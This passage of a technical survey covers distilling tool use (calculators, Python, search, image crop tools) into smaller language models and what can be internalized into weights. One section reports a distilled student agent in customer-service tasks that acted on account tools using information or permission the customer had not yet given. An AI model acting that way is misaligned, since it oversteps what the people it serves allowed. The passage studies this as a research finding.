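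The unintended internalization is small. On ASDiv, the trained model scored 30.8 points above the comparison model with its calculator and 5.2 points above it without, so about a sixth of the gain remained without the tool. The share was similar on MAWPS, about a fifth on SQuAD and only about a twentieth on SVAMP. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, the model without its tools gained about one point or less. A developer who trains on unmasked results can expect some unintended internalization, but these results don't justify removing the calculator.

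Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure with four smaller models, and those below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most of the tools. Larger models got better at both solving the problems alone and using the tools, so the gap between results with and without tools stayed large.

### Students that write programs

In these tests, Toolformer could make at most one call per input, and its training data had no examples of using one tool's result in another call, so it could not have handled the currency example. A programming language removes part of this limit, because a single program can carry out a series of calculations.

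Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *PaD*, used this for what they call program-aided distillation. The teacher, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, received four handwritten examples and then wrote Python programs to solve questions from GSM8K. An interpreter ran every program, and Zhu and colleagues threw out those that crashed or returned a wrong answer. The student learned to write the remaining programs:

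L = −log p(program | question)

For the first half of the currency example, the student would write "total = 384 * 19" and the interpreter would compute the product. At deployment, the interpreter's output is the answer. The student never reads an observation, so there is nothing to mask, and it never has to learn that 384 × 19 is 7,296. For the second half, the student would still have to write the exchange rate into the program from memory, unless the interpreter could access outside data.

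The interpreter also makes the training data easier to check. A written solution can contain a false step and still end in the right answer, because the teacher writes both the steps and the answer. With a program, the interpreter computes the answer from the steps, so a false step usually produces a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues assume it always does, but two errors can cancel, and a wrong formula can happen to give the right answer for one set of numbers.

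The students were versions of CodeT5, a model for program code, with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. With the same teacher, the largest student solved 21.7 percent of GSM8K problems when it learned from 5,900 programs and 13.5 percent when it learned from 7,400 written solutions. On SVAMP, it scored 36.7 percent with programs and 18.6 percent with written solutions.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from delegating the arithmetic, because the programs had passed a check that the written solutions had not, and Python is a more regular language than English. Zhu and colleagues emphasize Python's regularity. They found that models reached a lower loss on programs than on written reasoning with equal amounts of data, and they argue that a small model benefits because there are fewer ways to continue a program.

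They then generated several programs per question, trained the student to repair deliberately broken programs, and added a search over candidate steps. With these changes, the largest student reached 44.9 percent on GSM8K. Its score on a broad test of other abilities fell from 28.1 to 1.9, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 1.1, so the narrow training probably caused more of the drop than the programs did.

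The PaD student can't react to what its program returns. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added this ability. GPT-4 solved problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems, by alternating between reasoning and writing programs. After reading each program's output, it could correct the program, start on another part of the problem or give the answer. Gou and colleagues kept about 16,000 trajectories that had no tool errors and ended with the correct answer. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on these trajectories, leaving the program outputs out of the loss.

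Another experiment trained LLaMA-2 models on equal amounts of MATH data in three formats. Models that alternated between reasoning and programs beat models that only wrote programs by 6.7 points and models that only reasoned in words by 29.0 points. Handing the calculation to the interpreter therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the accompanying reasoning added the rest.

Gou and colleagues then used the students' own work as further training data. Trained models produced 64 trajectories for each training question. Those that reached the right answer without tool errors could go straight into the data. Gou and colleagues assumed that the failed trajectories often began soundly, so they cut each one off at various points and had a 34-billion-parameter model, itself trained on the GPT-4 trajectories, finish it. Adding a selection from both groups to the original data raised accuracy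 by an average of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. This resembles a second round of the loop, and having known answers to check against was an important help.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 student solved 40.1 percent of MATH. This was a striking result in 2023, when WizardMath, a model of the same size that Microsoft researchers and others had trained to reason without tools, solved 10.7 percent. The remaining errors are more informative today. Gou and colleagues sorted 100 failures by hand and found that 38 were errors of reasoning, which an exact calculator does little to prevent. Another 28 involved unsuitable use of the tool, a persistent syntax error or a crash, and 21 were misread diagrams.

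### Agent Distillation

ToRA's smallest students had 7 billion parameters, and Python was their only tool. Kang and colleagues asked whether much smaller students could learn to use both code and retrieval. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and the students were models from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The training questions came from HotpotQA (1,000) and MATH (2,000). The teacher worked on each question once, in cycles of thought, action and observation. Every action was Python code, which could calculate something or search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues kept the trajectories with correct answers and trained the students on them with the observations masked. They added two techniques, one for recording the teacher and one for running the student.

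The first, the *first-thought prefix*, came from a weakness in the teacher. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, the 32B model scored 79.2 percent when it reasoned in words and 69.2 percent when it worked as an agent. Kang and colleagues noticed that when reasoning in words, it began by working out what the problem required, but as an agent it tended to announce a calculation immediately. They therefore had the teacher write the first step of a solution in words and used that step to begin the agent's first thought. The student learns from the resulting trajectories and doesn't need the prefix at deployment.

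The second technique, *self-consistent action generation*, deals with faulty code. At each step, the student writes eight candidate thoughts, each with an action. An interpreter runs the actions, and the host program discards those that fail and chooses one with the most common result. If five of eight programs return 7,296, one returns 7,286 and two crash, the agent continues with one of the five.

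The main baseline was chain-of-thought distillation, which is ordinary reasoning distillation without tools. Another version also received Wikipedia passages retrieved in advance. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter student, with the average over eight benchmarks. GSM-Hard consists of school math problems with large or unusual numbers.

| Training of the 3B student | Average | GSM-Hard | MATH500 | HotpotQA |
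|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason in steps | 29.2 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 38.6 |
| Chain-of-thought distillation | 27.7 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| Chain-of-thought distillation with retrieved passages | 28.5 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 40.6 |
| Agent Distillation | 33.6 | 64.2 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| Agent Distillation with first-thought prefix | 34.4 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| Agent Distillation with both additions | 36.6 | 65.4 | 60.2 | 49.4 |

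Agent Distillation clearly did best on average and on GSM-Hard, where exact arithmetic with awkward numbers matters most. It also did best on HotpotQA, ahead of even the student with retrieved passages. That student received its passages once, before it started to reason, while the agent could read a result and search again.

However, the main baseline is rather weak, because chain-of-thought distillation left the 3B student slightly worse on average than before training. The full method gained 8.9 points over that baseline and 7.4 points over the untrained student.

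Agent Distillation, which retains the tools, scored lower than chain-of-thought distillation on MATH500 (54.0 against 61.8), and even with both additions it reached only 60.2. Kang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5 models had already been trained heavily on written mathematics of this kind. They also found that code suits some problems poorly, particularly precalculus problems that require applying a property of a trigonometric function and involve little calculation.

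The results for the other sizes support the idea that a student's existing skill matters. Even without the additions, the 0.5B and 1.5B students did slightly better on MATH500 with tools than with written reasoning (30.4 against 28.6, and 46.8 against 46.4). The 7B student did much worse with tools (62.2 against 72.6). Switching to code may make a strong student give up a method that works, while a weak student has little skill to lose. The teacher had the same problem when it produced the trajectories its students learned from.

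The additions also require more computation, since a student that writes eight candidates per step does far more work than one that writes a single solution. When Kang and colleagues gave the 3B chain-of-thought student a comparable amount of computation and let it vote among several solutions, it improved further on MATH500 and stayed ahead of the agent, but the agent stayed ahead on the harder AIME competition problems. Voting barely helped the chain-of-thought student on factual questions, presumably because answers drawn from the same memory tend to lack the same facts.

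These results don't show whether a student could have internalized the tools. The chain-of-thought teacher had no tools, so its students never saw what the calculator or the search returned. It was also a weaker teacher, scoring 36.8 percent on HotpotQA, while the same model working as an agent scored 56.4. To test internalization, a developer would train a student on the agent's own trajectories, rewritten as ordinary reasoning. *From Collaboration to Capability* (2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter students distilled with and without Python, but its tool-free student also learns from a teacher that has no tool.

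The first-thought prefix also made the students search less, which bears directly on retention. Kang and colleagues suggest that the prefix leads the teacher to state facts in its reasoning, and that students who imitate this rely on their own memory when they should search. Masking the observations does not prevent this, because the teacher wrote these facts itself. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The 3B student improved from 37.6 to 43.2 on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step factual questions, but lost 0.8 points on HotpotQA.

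### Small students that search too little

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, examined the same problem with newer models, using Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the main student. The small models searched less than the large ones, even though they store less knowledge and so would seem to need to search more. They often made up an answer, and sometimes they failed to write a valid call.

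Ordinary distillation hardly changed this. After training on the teacher's successful trajectories for HotpotQA training questions, the student made 1.89 searches per question, while the teacher made 3.02. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the trajectories, in which the teacher often relied on its memory instead of searching. When a large model skips a search because it knows the answer, a small model trained on that trajectory learns to skip the search too, even though it doesn't know the answer.

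To fix this, they filtered the trajectories more strictly, keeping only those in which the teacher got its information by searching and removing those with phrases such as "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy. The scores in the table measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
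| 1.7B student before training | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| After ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| After distillation with the Always-Search Policy | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
| 32B teacher | 3.02 | 60.3 | 73.1 |

Distillation with the stricter filter scored 9.7 points higher on HotpotQA than ordinary distillation. The 15.3-point gain in the paper's abstract is measured against the student before training. But on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder search benchmark, the student's score stayed at about 10, while the teacher reached 21.

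Liu and colleagues also tested whether a student could safely decide for itself when to search. They estimated the model's confidence for each search query and had it answer from memory the ones it was most confident about. When the teacher answered the top 10 percent this way, its score fell by 0.6 points. The student lost 4.8 points at 5 percent and 15.0 points at 10 percent. Searching every time seems sensible for a model this small, even though some searches will be unnecessary.

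Unlike the other things a student can copy, such as how to write a well-formed search query, the decision to call a tool depends on what the particular model can answer without it. A teacher's correct decision can therefore be wrong for its student.

A student that always searches depends heavily on the search engine. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the results with failed searches, the students trained to always search lost about two points, while the ordinarily distilled student lost 12.1. But a failed search is easy to recognize, so a plausible false page would be a harder test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate results.

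### Training on the student's own calls

In all of these methods, the student mostly learns from trajectories that went well. At deployment it makes mistakes that its teacher never made, and then it has to continue from a situation that its training didn't cover. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the trajectories. The teacher reads each one and assigns a probability to every token that the student wrote. Training then minimizes

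L = Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)],

where the sum covers only tokens yₜ that the student wrote itself, and each probability is conditional on everything before the token. Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does become more probable, and the others become less so. Tool results stay in the context and outside the sum, as with a loss mask.

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SOD* that tools make this method unstable. A student reasoning only in text drifts away from its teacher gradually, but one bad call to a Python interpreter can put an error message or a wrong number into the context, and the next call builds on it. After several such errors, the trajectory is one the teacher would rarely produce, so the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide to what the student should do next.

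Their method, step-wise on-policy distillation, gives less weight to the teacher at such points. For each step k, they compute dₖ, the average absolute difference between the two models' log probabilities. Apart from a small constant for stability, the weight of a step comes down to

wₖ = min(d₁/dₖ, 1 + δ),

where δ limits how far the weight can rise above one. If the difference is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 after two failed calls, the teacher's signal counts for only a quarter as much. If the student recovers and the difference shrinks again, the weight goes back up.

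Students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters learned to solve hard mathematics, science and programming problems with Python. The 1.7B student averaged 17.1 percent before training and 25.9 after imitating recorded trajectories. Plain on-policy distillation brought it to 36.3 and the weighted version to 43.0, while its 4B teacher scored 61.6. The weighted version also included reinforcement learning on correct answers, but it reached 40.8 without this, so most of its gain over plain distillation came from the weighting.

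Ignoring everything after the first failed call worked badly, averaging 31.9. A student evidently needs to learn how to recover from failed calls, and it can only learn this from what follows them. Reinforcement learning alone did slightly worse than imitation for the 1.7B student (25.4 against 25.9), and during it the students largely stopped making multi-step use of the interpreter. The 0.6B student got worse when it imitated recordings, falling from 12.2 to 9.0. Kang and colleagues had improved a student of similar size by imitation, but mostly on easier problems.

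Further training can also unintentionally undo retention. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using teachers trained for different kinds of tasks. They then gave every student the same mathematics problems and an optional Python tool.

| What the student practiced | Share of trajectories with a tool call | Accuracy |
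|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 70.4 | 16.7 |
| Mathematics with Python | 73.0 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics in words | 14.4 | 38.0 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 11.5 | 38.3 |

Practice with Python preserved the calls and made them far more successful. Practice in words more than doubled the accuracy but replaced most of the calls with written derivations. The student in the last row, trained on the text game, acts on its surroundings at every turn of the game, yet after training it was less likely to use Python than any other student. A habit of acting in one environment evidently doesn't carry over to the tools of another.

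The household training had a worse effect on customer service tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change the customer's account. Success fell from 41.5 to 6.6 percent. In one case, the student asked for the customer's ID and, without waiting for a reply, looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation. A language model reviewed the trajectories and found that 55.8 percent contained calls like this, which relied on information or permission the customer had not yet given, up from 0.5 percent before training. The student had not simply copied this habit from its teacher, which rarely combined a request with a call on these tasks.

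Kong and colleagues suggest that the game had trained the student to get all its information from its surroundings and never to wait for a person. Adding customer service tasks to the training removed the detected violations and raised success to 68.9 percent. With data from the game alone, they could repair only part of the damage. They compared the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning and left out the 5 percent of tokens whose probability this training had raised least or lowered. In that experiment, success on customer service rose from 11.5 to 29.9 percent, still well below the untrained model's rate, and the student learned the game somewhat less well.

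## Which tool contributions can be learned into weights

Before developers remove the calculator or the search engine from a student model, they need to know whether training could replace it. Cui and colleagues, who work with models that read images, distinguish two kinds of tool result. A result is *computation-bound* if the model could work it out from its input, and *information-bound* if it contains something the input lacks. In the currency example, the product 7,296 is computation-bound and the rate of 1.10 is information-bound.

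For tools that look up facts, it also matters whether the fact changes. A student can memorize the year euro coins entered circulation during training, because the answer is always the same. But the answer to "What is today's exchange rate?" usually changes from day to day while the wording stays the same, so a student that receives only the question can't learn to answer it correctly every day.

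| Tool result | Does the input determine it? | Could training replace the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| 384 × 19 | Yes | Yes, for numbers up to some length |
| A long list of names in alphabetical order | Yes | Only if the model can keep track of the whole list |
| The year euro coins entered circulation | No, but it never changes | Yes, by memorization |
| Today's euro–dollar rate | No, and it changes | No |
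| The output of an unfamiliar program | Yes, if the program and all its data are in the input | Sometimes, for short runs |
| Small print in a reduced image | Only if the letters survive the reduction | Only at a sufficient resolution |

The same tool can return computation-bound or information-bound results. A Python interpreter's result is computation-bound when it multiplies two numbers from the question, but information-bound when its program reads a file the model has never seen. A search engine usually supplies information the model lacks, but a search through a contract already in the prompt only saves the model the work of finding the clause.

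Developers can also make a result learnable by changing the input. If the host program writes the current exchange rate at the top of every prompt, converting to dollars requires only arithmetic. The student no longer needs to search for the rate, although the host program still has to obtain it.

### Testing what the model can see

With images, it is often unclear whether a model can learn what a tool contributes. The model usually receives a reduced copy of the image because its developers limit the number of pixels it processes. If a photograph of a receipt is 4,000 pixels high and the model gets a version 1,000 pixels high, letters that were 20 pixels tall become 5 pixels tall. A text-recognition tool that works on the original can read them, but the model may not be able to.

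Cui and colleagues sort such cases with what they call an encoder-view probe. They start from questions that the model gets wrong alone and right when it receives the tool's result. They put each image through the model's own preprocessing, enlarge the reduced copy again, and rerun the tool on that. If I is the original image, Φ_B the reduction to a budget of B pixels, U the enlargement, T the tool and c the arguments of the call, a question counts as computation-bound exactly when

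answer(T(U(Φ_B(I)), c)) = correct answer,

where answer(…) is what the model replies after reading the tool's result. If the tool can still rescue the answer from the reduced copy, the evidence was in the model's input all along. If it can't, the tool had been supplying pixels that the model never received.

The probe can err in both directions. A tool that reads blurred text poorly will fail on letters that a better reader could make out, and the question will then count as information-bound even though the reduced image still contains the information. The probe also tests the reduced image rather than the model encoder's internal representation of it, so it would miss any detail lost during encoding.

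Cui and colleagues used the probe to find out what a model absorbs from a tool when nobody tries to make it do so. They trained copies of one model on the same data with reinforcement learning, some with visual tools and some without, in four runs each. The *internalization rate* compares the two groups after taking the tools away from both. At a given training step, it is

(questions that the tool-trained model gets right and the other model gets wrong) / (all questions in the group),

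where every question is one that the tool had been able to repair. Comparing the two models removes the improvement that reinforcement learning would have brought anyway.

On computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and then fell to 0.14. On information-bound questions, it stayed at about 0.02, which Cui and colleagues regard as noise. The boundary between the two kinds was around the size of one encoder patch, the small square of pixels the model processes as a unit. When Cui and colleagues gave the model the information-bound images at a higher resolution, it internalized those questions almost as well as the computation-bound ones. The obstacle had therefore been the missing pixels rather than the difficulty of the questions.

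I would not take 0.14 as an exact measure, though.

The formula counts the questions that only the tool-trained model solves and ignores those that only the other model solves, so two equally good models with somewhat different errors would also get a rate above zero. This effect is smaller for information-bound questions, where both models mostly fail, so the 0.02 probably understates the noise in the other group.

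The tool-trained model also retained less than it might have. The gap between its accuracy with and without tools shrank from 0.064 at step 125 to 0.036, which suggests that it was learning to do part of the tools' work itself, but its training did not reward it for retaining this ability. When Cui and colleagues trained a model specifically to reproduce the tools' results, the rate on computation-bound questions reached 0.42. Even then, seeing the evidence did not guarantee that the model learned to use it.

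Some tool results contribute little of either kind. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed over 70 percent of the gain from training with a crop-and-zoom tool to improvements in the model's vision without the tool. In another study they cite, replacing the returned crops with text placeholders gave comparable performance. Removing such a tool may barely reduce performance.

### Computations that one pass can't hold

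A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas a tool can run for as long as the task requires. Evans and colleagues conclude that when developers alternate amplification and distillation, they can't generally distill an exponential tree of model calls into a single call. If every problem splits into two smaller ones and the splitting goes 30 levels deep, the tree ends in about a billion small problems, and the distilled model would have to do the work of all those calls in one pass.

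Sometimes a computation has a shortcut, as with long multiplication, which needs only 16 single-digit products, plus the additions, to multiply two four-digit numbers. In other cases an approximation is good enough, as with the Go and chess networks that play well without searching the game tree. A calculator is harder to replace in this respect, because an approximate product is wrong.

Written reasoning gives a model more forward passes, but it is slow. Suppose an unfamiliar program runs a loop 100 million times. An interpreter can finish this in seconds, while a model that writes one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, would need more than eleven days. Calling the interpreter is still the only sensible way to get a computation-bound result like this.

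### Why multiplication is hard to learn

A small network has ample capacity to multiply short numbers, but ordinary training often fails to teach it how. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tested transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained on only the factors and the product got fewer than 1 percent right, and a twelve-layer model did no better.

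They then trained the same two-layer architecture with *implicit chain-of-thought*. At first, the training examples contain the written intermediate steps. In each later round of training, the developer deletes more of them, until only the factors and the product are left. This model got 100 percent right without writing any steps.

The product of 384 and 19 shows what the model has to keep track of. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, and let rₖ be the carry. For each digit k of the answer, the model needs

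ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summed over all i and j with i + j = k.

The digit is the remainder of ĉₖ after division by 10, and the carry is the number of whole tens.

| k | Products of digits | Total with carry, ĉₖ | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×9 = 36 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 8×9 + 4×1 = 76 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3×9 + 8×1 = 35 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3×1 = 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The digits give 7,296 when read from the bottom up. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten of the 16 digit-by-digit products, and the model has to gather these from all over the input.

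The failed model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one quickly, and the third from the right somewhat later, but it never learned the four in between. The successful model's first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could also read ĉₖ far more accurately from the successful model's internal state than from the failed model's.

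As a check, the researchers again trained the model without written steps, but added a second objective that made it predict ĉₖ from its internal state at each digit, and it learned to multiply. The two-layer network had always been able to represent the solution, but ordinary training had settled on a poor partial one. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) also found that the training setup mattered a great deal. Writing the answer's digits in reverse order left accuracy at 0.0 percent, adding layers raised it to 8.7 percent, and adding more easy examples raised it to 99.9 percent.

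These results are a problem for a developer who wants to distill a calculator. A calculator returns 7,296 but none of the products in the table, so a student that learns to predict its output receives much the same training that failed here. The developer has to generate the intermediate steps separately and then decide how quickly to withdraw them. Evans and colleagues point out that the task is harder still in the loop, where a model trains on its own earlier answers, including the errors, instead of on correct products.

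According to Bai and colleagues, making the model larger does not solve the problem either. They cite their own twelve-layer model and earlier work in which a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model leveled off at 95 percent accuracy, which would still put a wrong product on one invoice in twenty.

### Tasks that outgrow the model's memory

Sorting raises a different problem, because a model has to keep the list in memory. This matters most for *state space models*, an alternative to transformers that compresses all its input into a fixed-size memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) proved that these models fail at tasks where the number of likely outputs keeps growing with the size of the problem.

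The proof is by counting. Once the model has read the list, its output depends only on the state of its memory, so it can't produce more different answers than its memory has states. A 64-bit memory has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. That is enough in principle to distinguish all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of twenty items, but twenty-one items have about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ orders, so some of these must lead to the same state. Real models have far larger memories, but any memory of fixed size is too small for a long enough list.

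If the number of outputs needed to cover a share α of the cases grows without limit as problems get larger, then beyond some problem size the model's error rate is at least 1 − α. Writing out reasoning of any length doesn't help, because the model still has to keep track of its work in the same fixed-size memory. A single tool call before the answer doesn't help either. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, because they can look back at the whole text and their working memory grows with it.

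Repeated tool calls remove the limit for state space models too. Malach and colleagues gave models a tool that can move a pointer through the text and read the symbol under it, and trained them on recorded calls with the observations masked. Mamba, a state space model, was trained to add numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. It also learned to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, and generalized to 1,000 digits. Pythia, a transformer trained the same way, reached 79 percent accuracy on multiplication at 20 digits when the second factor had one digit, and did much worse beyond that. Having enough memory in principle evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns a procedure that works at every length.

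In this experiment, the model does the arithmetic on individual digits itself and uses the tool for storage. A developer can therefore internalize part of a computation and keep using a tool for the rest. Training still has to cover the procedure step by step, and Malach and colleagues generated those steps with a program that could already multiply. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with every added disk, Mamba generalized from eight disks in training to only twelve, with 49 percent accuracy.

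Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, state the boundary more exactly for models with a fixed memory. If a tool's own memory can be in |M| different states, the model can take over its work at a cost of at most

⌈log₂|M|⌉ + a constant

additional bits. A tool with 1,024 states thus costs ten bits and a little more. A tool with an unlimited tape that the model can read and write has no such price, because no fixed number of bits can replace it. Zubić and colleagues are concerned only with what a model could represent. As the multiplication experiments show, training may not find a solution even when one fits.

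### How many facts fit

Facts that never change can go into the weights, and the number of weights limits how many. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, derived a lower bound for facts such as a person's birthplace or occupation. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different configurations. Suppose there are N people, and attribute a can take Vₐ different values. Every possible set of facts needs its own configuration, so

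P ≥ (N / b) · Σₐ log₂ Vₐ.

In the experiment by Houliston and colleagues, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). The base-2 logarithms of these counts add up to about 31.2 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. The researchers cite a practical capacity for language models of about 2 bits per parameter, estimated from earlier measurements. At that rate, storing a fact would take about 3.9 parameters.

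They trained very small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that could recall at least 95 percent of the facts. The size they needed followed roughly the line

P = 8.14 × (number of facts) + 5,171.

Each additional fact took about twice as many parameters as the estimate suggests. The bound assumes that the facts are independent of each other. When Houliston and colleagues made the facts more predictable from one another, smaller models were enough.

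The approximate proportionality also appears in other work. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters stored one million facts at 80 percent accuracy, and one with 160 million stored seven million. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound proportional to F log F for F facts, which grows slightly faster than the number of facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that memorization in ordinary training also depends on how popular the subject is. A student is therefore likely to have gaps on less popular subjects, which are the ones a user would want to search for.

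The capacity is still large enough for many practical purposes. For example, the daily exchange rates of 150 currencies against the euro over 5,000 trading days, or about two decades, amount to 750,000 facts. If each rate can take 10,000 distinguishable values, each fact requires about 13.3 bits, for a total of about ten million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rates would fit into five million parameters, a tiny part of a model with several billion. A student model could store all these rates, but its weights would still not contain today's rates.

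A model that looks facts up doesn't need more parameters as the database grows. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can, in principle, copy the name from the question into a query and then copy the result into the answer. The required size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people. In their experiment, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

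Below that point, the models trained to use the database memorized the particular facts in training and did worse on databases they hadn't seen than a model that always gives the same answer. A developer who wants a student to keep using a search engine should therefore record searches on many different subjects. Developers can also discourage memorization by masking retrieved facts out of the training loss. *KARLA* (2026) describes models that learned to look things up because their developers did this throughout pretraining.

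### Adding facts and replacing old ones

Storing new facts in an existing model can also damage what it learned earlier. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) presented tests on existing language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. As the models memorized more facts, their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell, and the probabilities they assigned to ordinary text moved away from their original values. Models that learned to query a database instead stayed close to their starting point on both measures and needed far fewer training steps.

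Some evidence suggests that such training also encourages false answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models learned new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose roughly in proportion. This fits the concern about a student that learns to write exchange rates it has no means of knowing. Odonnat's results show a broader loss of ability with newer models, but they don't measure hallucination directly.

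Facts that change after training cause errors even if the student memorized them perfectly. Suppose a student has learned a shop's price list, and each price has a 1 percent chance of changing each day. After 90 days, only about 40 percent of the prices (0.99⁹⁰) will never have changed. The student will state the outdated prices as fluently as the current ones, and nothing in its weights indicates which are outdated. If the student looked prices up in a database instead, the shop would only have to update the entry.

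Researchers are looking for ways to make weights easier to update. Dugan and colleagues showed that they could swap a whole block of a model's weights for another containing new facts, and the model used those facts without retraining. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a way to write facts about individual users into small, separate parts of a model. When each fact had its own private part, the best models recalled at least 98 percent of up to 1,000 facts. When the facts shared a table, one model's recall fell from 68 percent with 100 facts to 35 percent with 1,000. These methods work best when they keep the facts separate from each other and from the rest of the model, which makes the weights resemble a database. Someone still has to notice that a fact has changed and supply the new value.

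## Training methods that take the tool away

A model can internalize part of a tool's work without anyone planning it. Toolformer's small gains in arithmetic with its tool calls disabled suggest this, but such gains are hard to interpret because a model that trains with a tool also practices the task. Researchers working on image models have tried to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice.

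### What remains after crop-and-zoom training

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, used reinforcement learning to train two models to answer questions about fine details in large images. The models could call a crop-and-zoom tool, which cuts out a region and returns it enlarged. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with this tool, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on whether the model used the tool.

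Ma and colleagues tested each model at regular intervals during training, both with and without the tool. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| With the tool available | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |

Let A₁(t) be the accuracy with the tool at training step t, A₀(t) the accuracy without it, and G(t) = A₁(t) − A₀(t) the gap between them. The improvement with the tool then splits into two parts:

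A₁(t) − A₁(0) = [A₀(t) − A₀(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)]

The first bracket is the intrinsic part, which the model keeps when the tool is gone. The second is the tool-induced part.

Cui and colleagues cite this research for the claim that over 70 percent of the gain was intrinsic, and Ma and colleagues describe their own result in similar terms. The figure comes from adding up the absolute sizes of the intrinsic and tool-induced parts over all of training. The tool-induced part made up 30 percent of this total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL, which leaves 70 and 78 percent for the intrinsic part. "Share of the gain" suggests a comparison of the first and last tests, which gives different numbers. Qwen2.5-VL improved by about 23 points with the tool and 15 without it, so about 64 percent of its gain remained without the tool. Qwen3-VL improved by 13 points with the tool and 16 without it,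 so its share would be over 100 percent.

Neither calculation shows that the model learned these abilities from the tool. When Ma and colleagues trained both models in the same way but without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4 percent, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8 percent, compared with 68.1 percent. Practice with the questions was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the intrinsic gain. Cui and colleagues' internalization rate controls for this effect, which is why it is at most 0.19 without deliberate training, far below 70 percent.

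To explain the gap G, Ma and colleagues compare each question's outcome with and without the tool and sort the changes into four terms. "Schema" here means the tool's description in the prompt, which can affect the answer even when the model doesn't call the tool.

| Term | Answer without the tool | Does the model call it? | Answer with the tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call gain | Wrong | Yes | Right |
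| Schema gain | Wrong | No | Right |
| Call harm | Right | Yes | Wrong |
| Schema harm | Right | No | Wrong |

The gap is the sum of the two gains minus the two harms. Each term is a product of three probabilities, for example:

call gain = P(wrong without the tool) × P(call | wrong without it) × P(right | call, wrong without it)

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without the tool, calls the tool on 20 of those 40, and then answers 5 of those 20 correctly, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points.

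Training mainly reduced the harm done by tool calls. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer alone, it got 39.8 percent of them wrong before training and 4.4 percent afterwards. On questions it couldn't answer alone, its success rate with the tool rose only from 9.7 to 13.2 percent, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41.1 to 36.6 percent. These rates understate what the models learned about using the tool, because the models had also learned to answer the easier questions alone, which left only harder ones in this group. On the questions that a model had failed before training, tool calls became considerably more successful.

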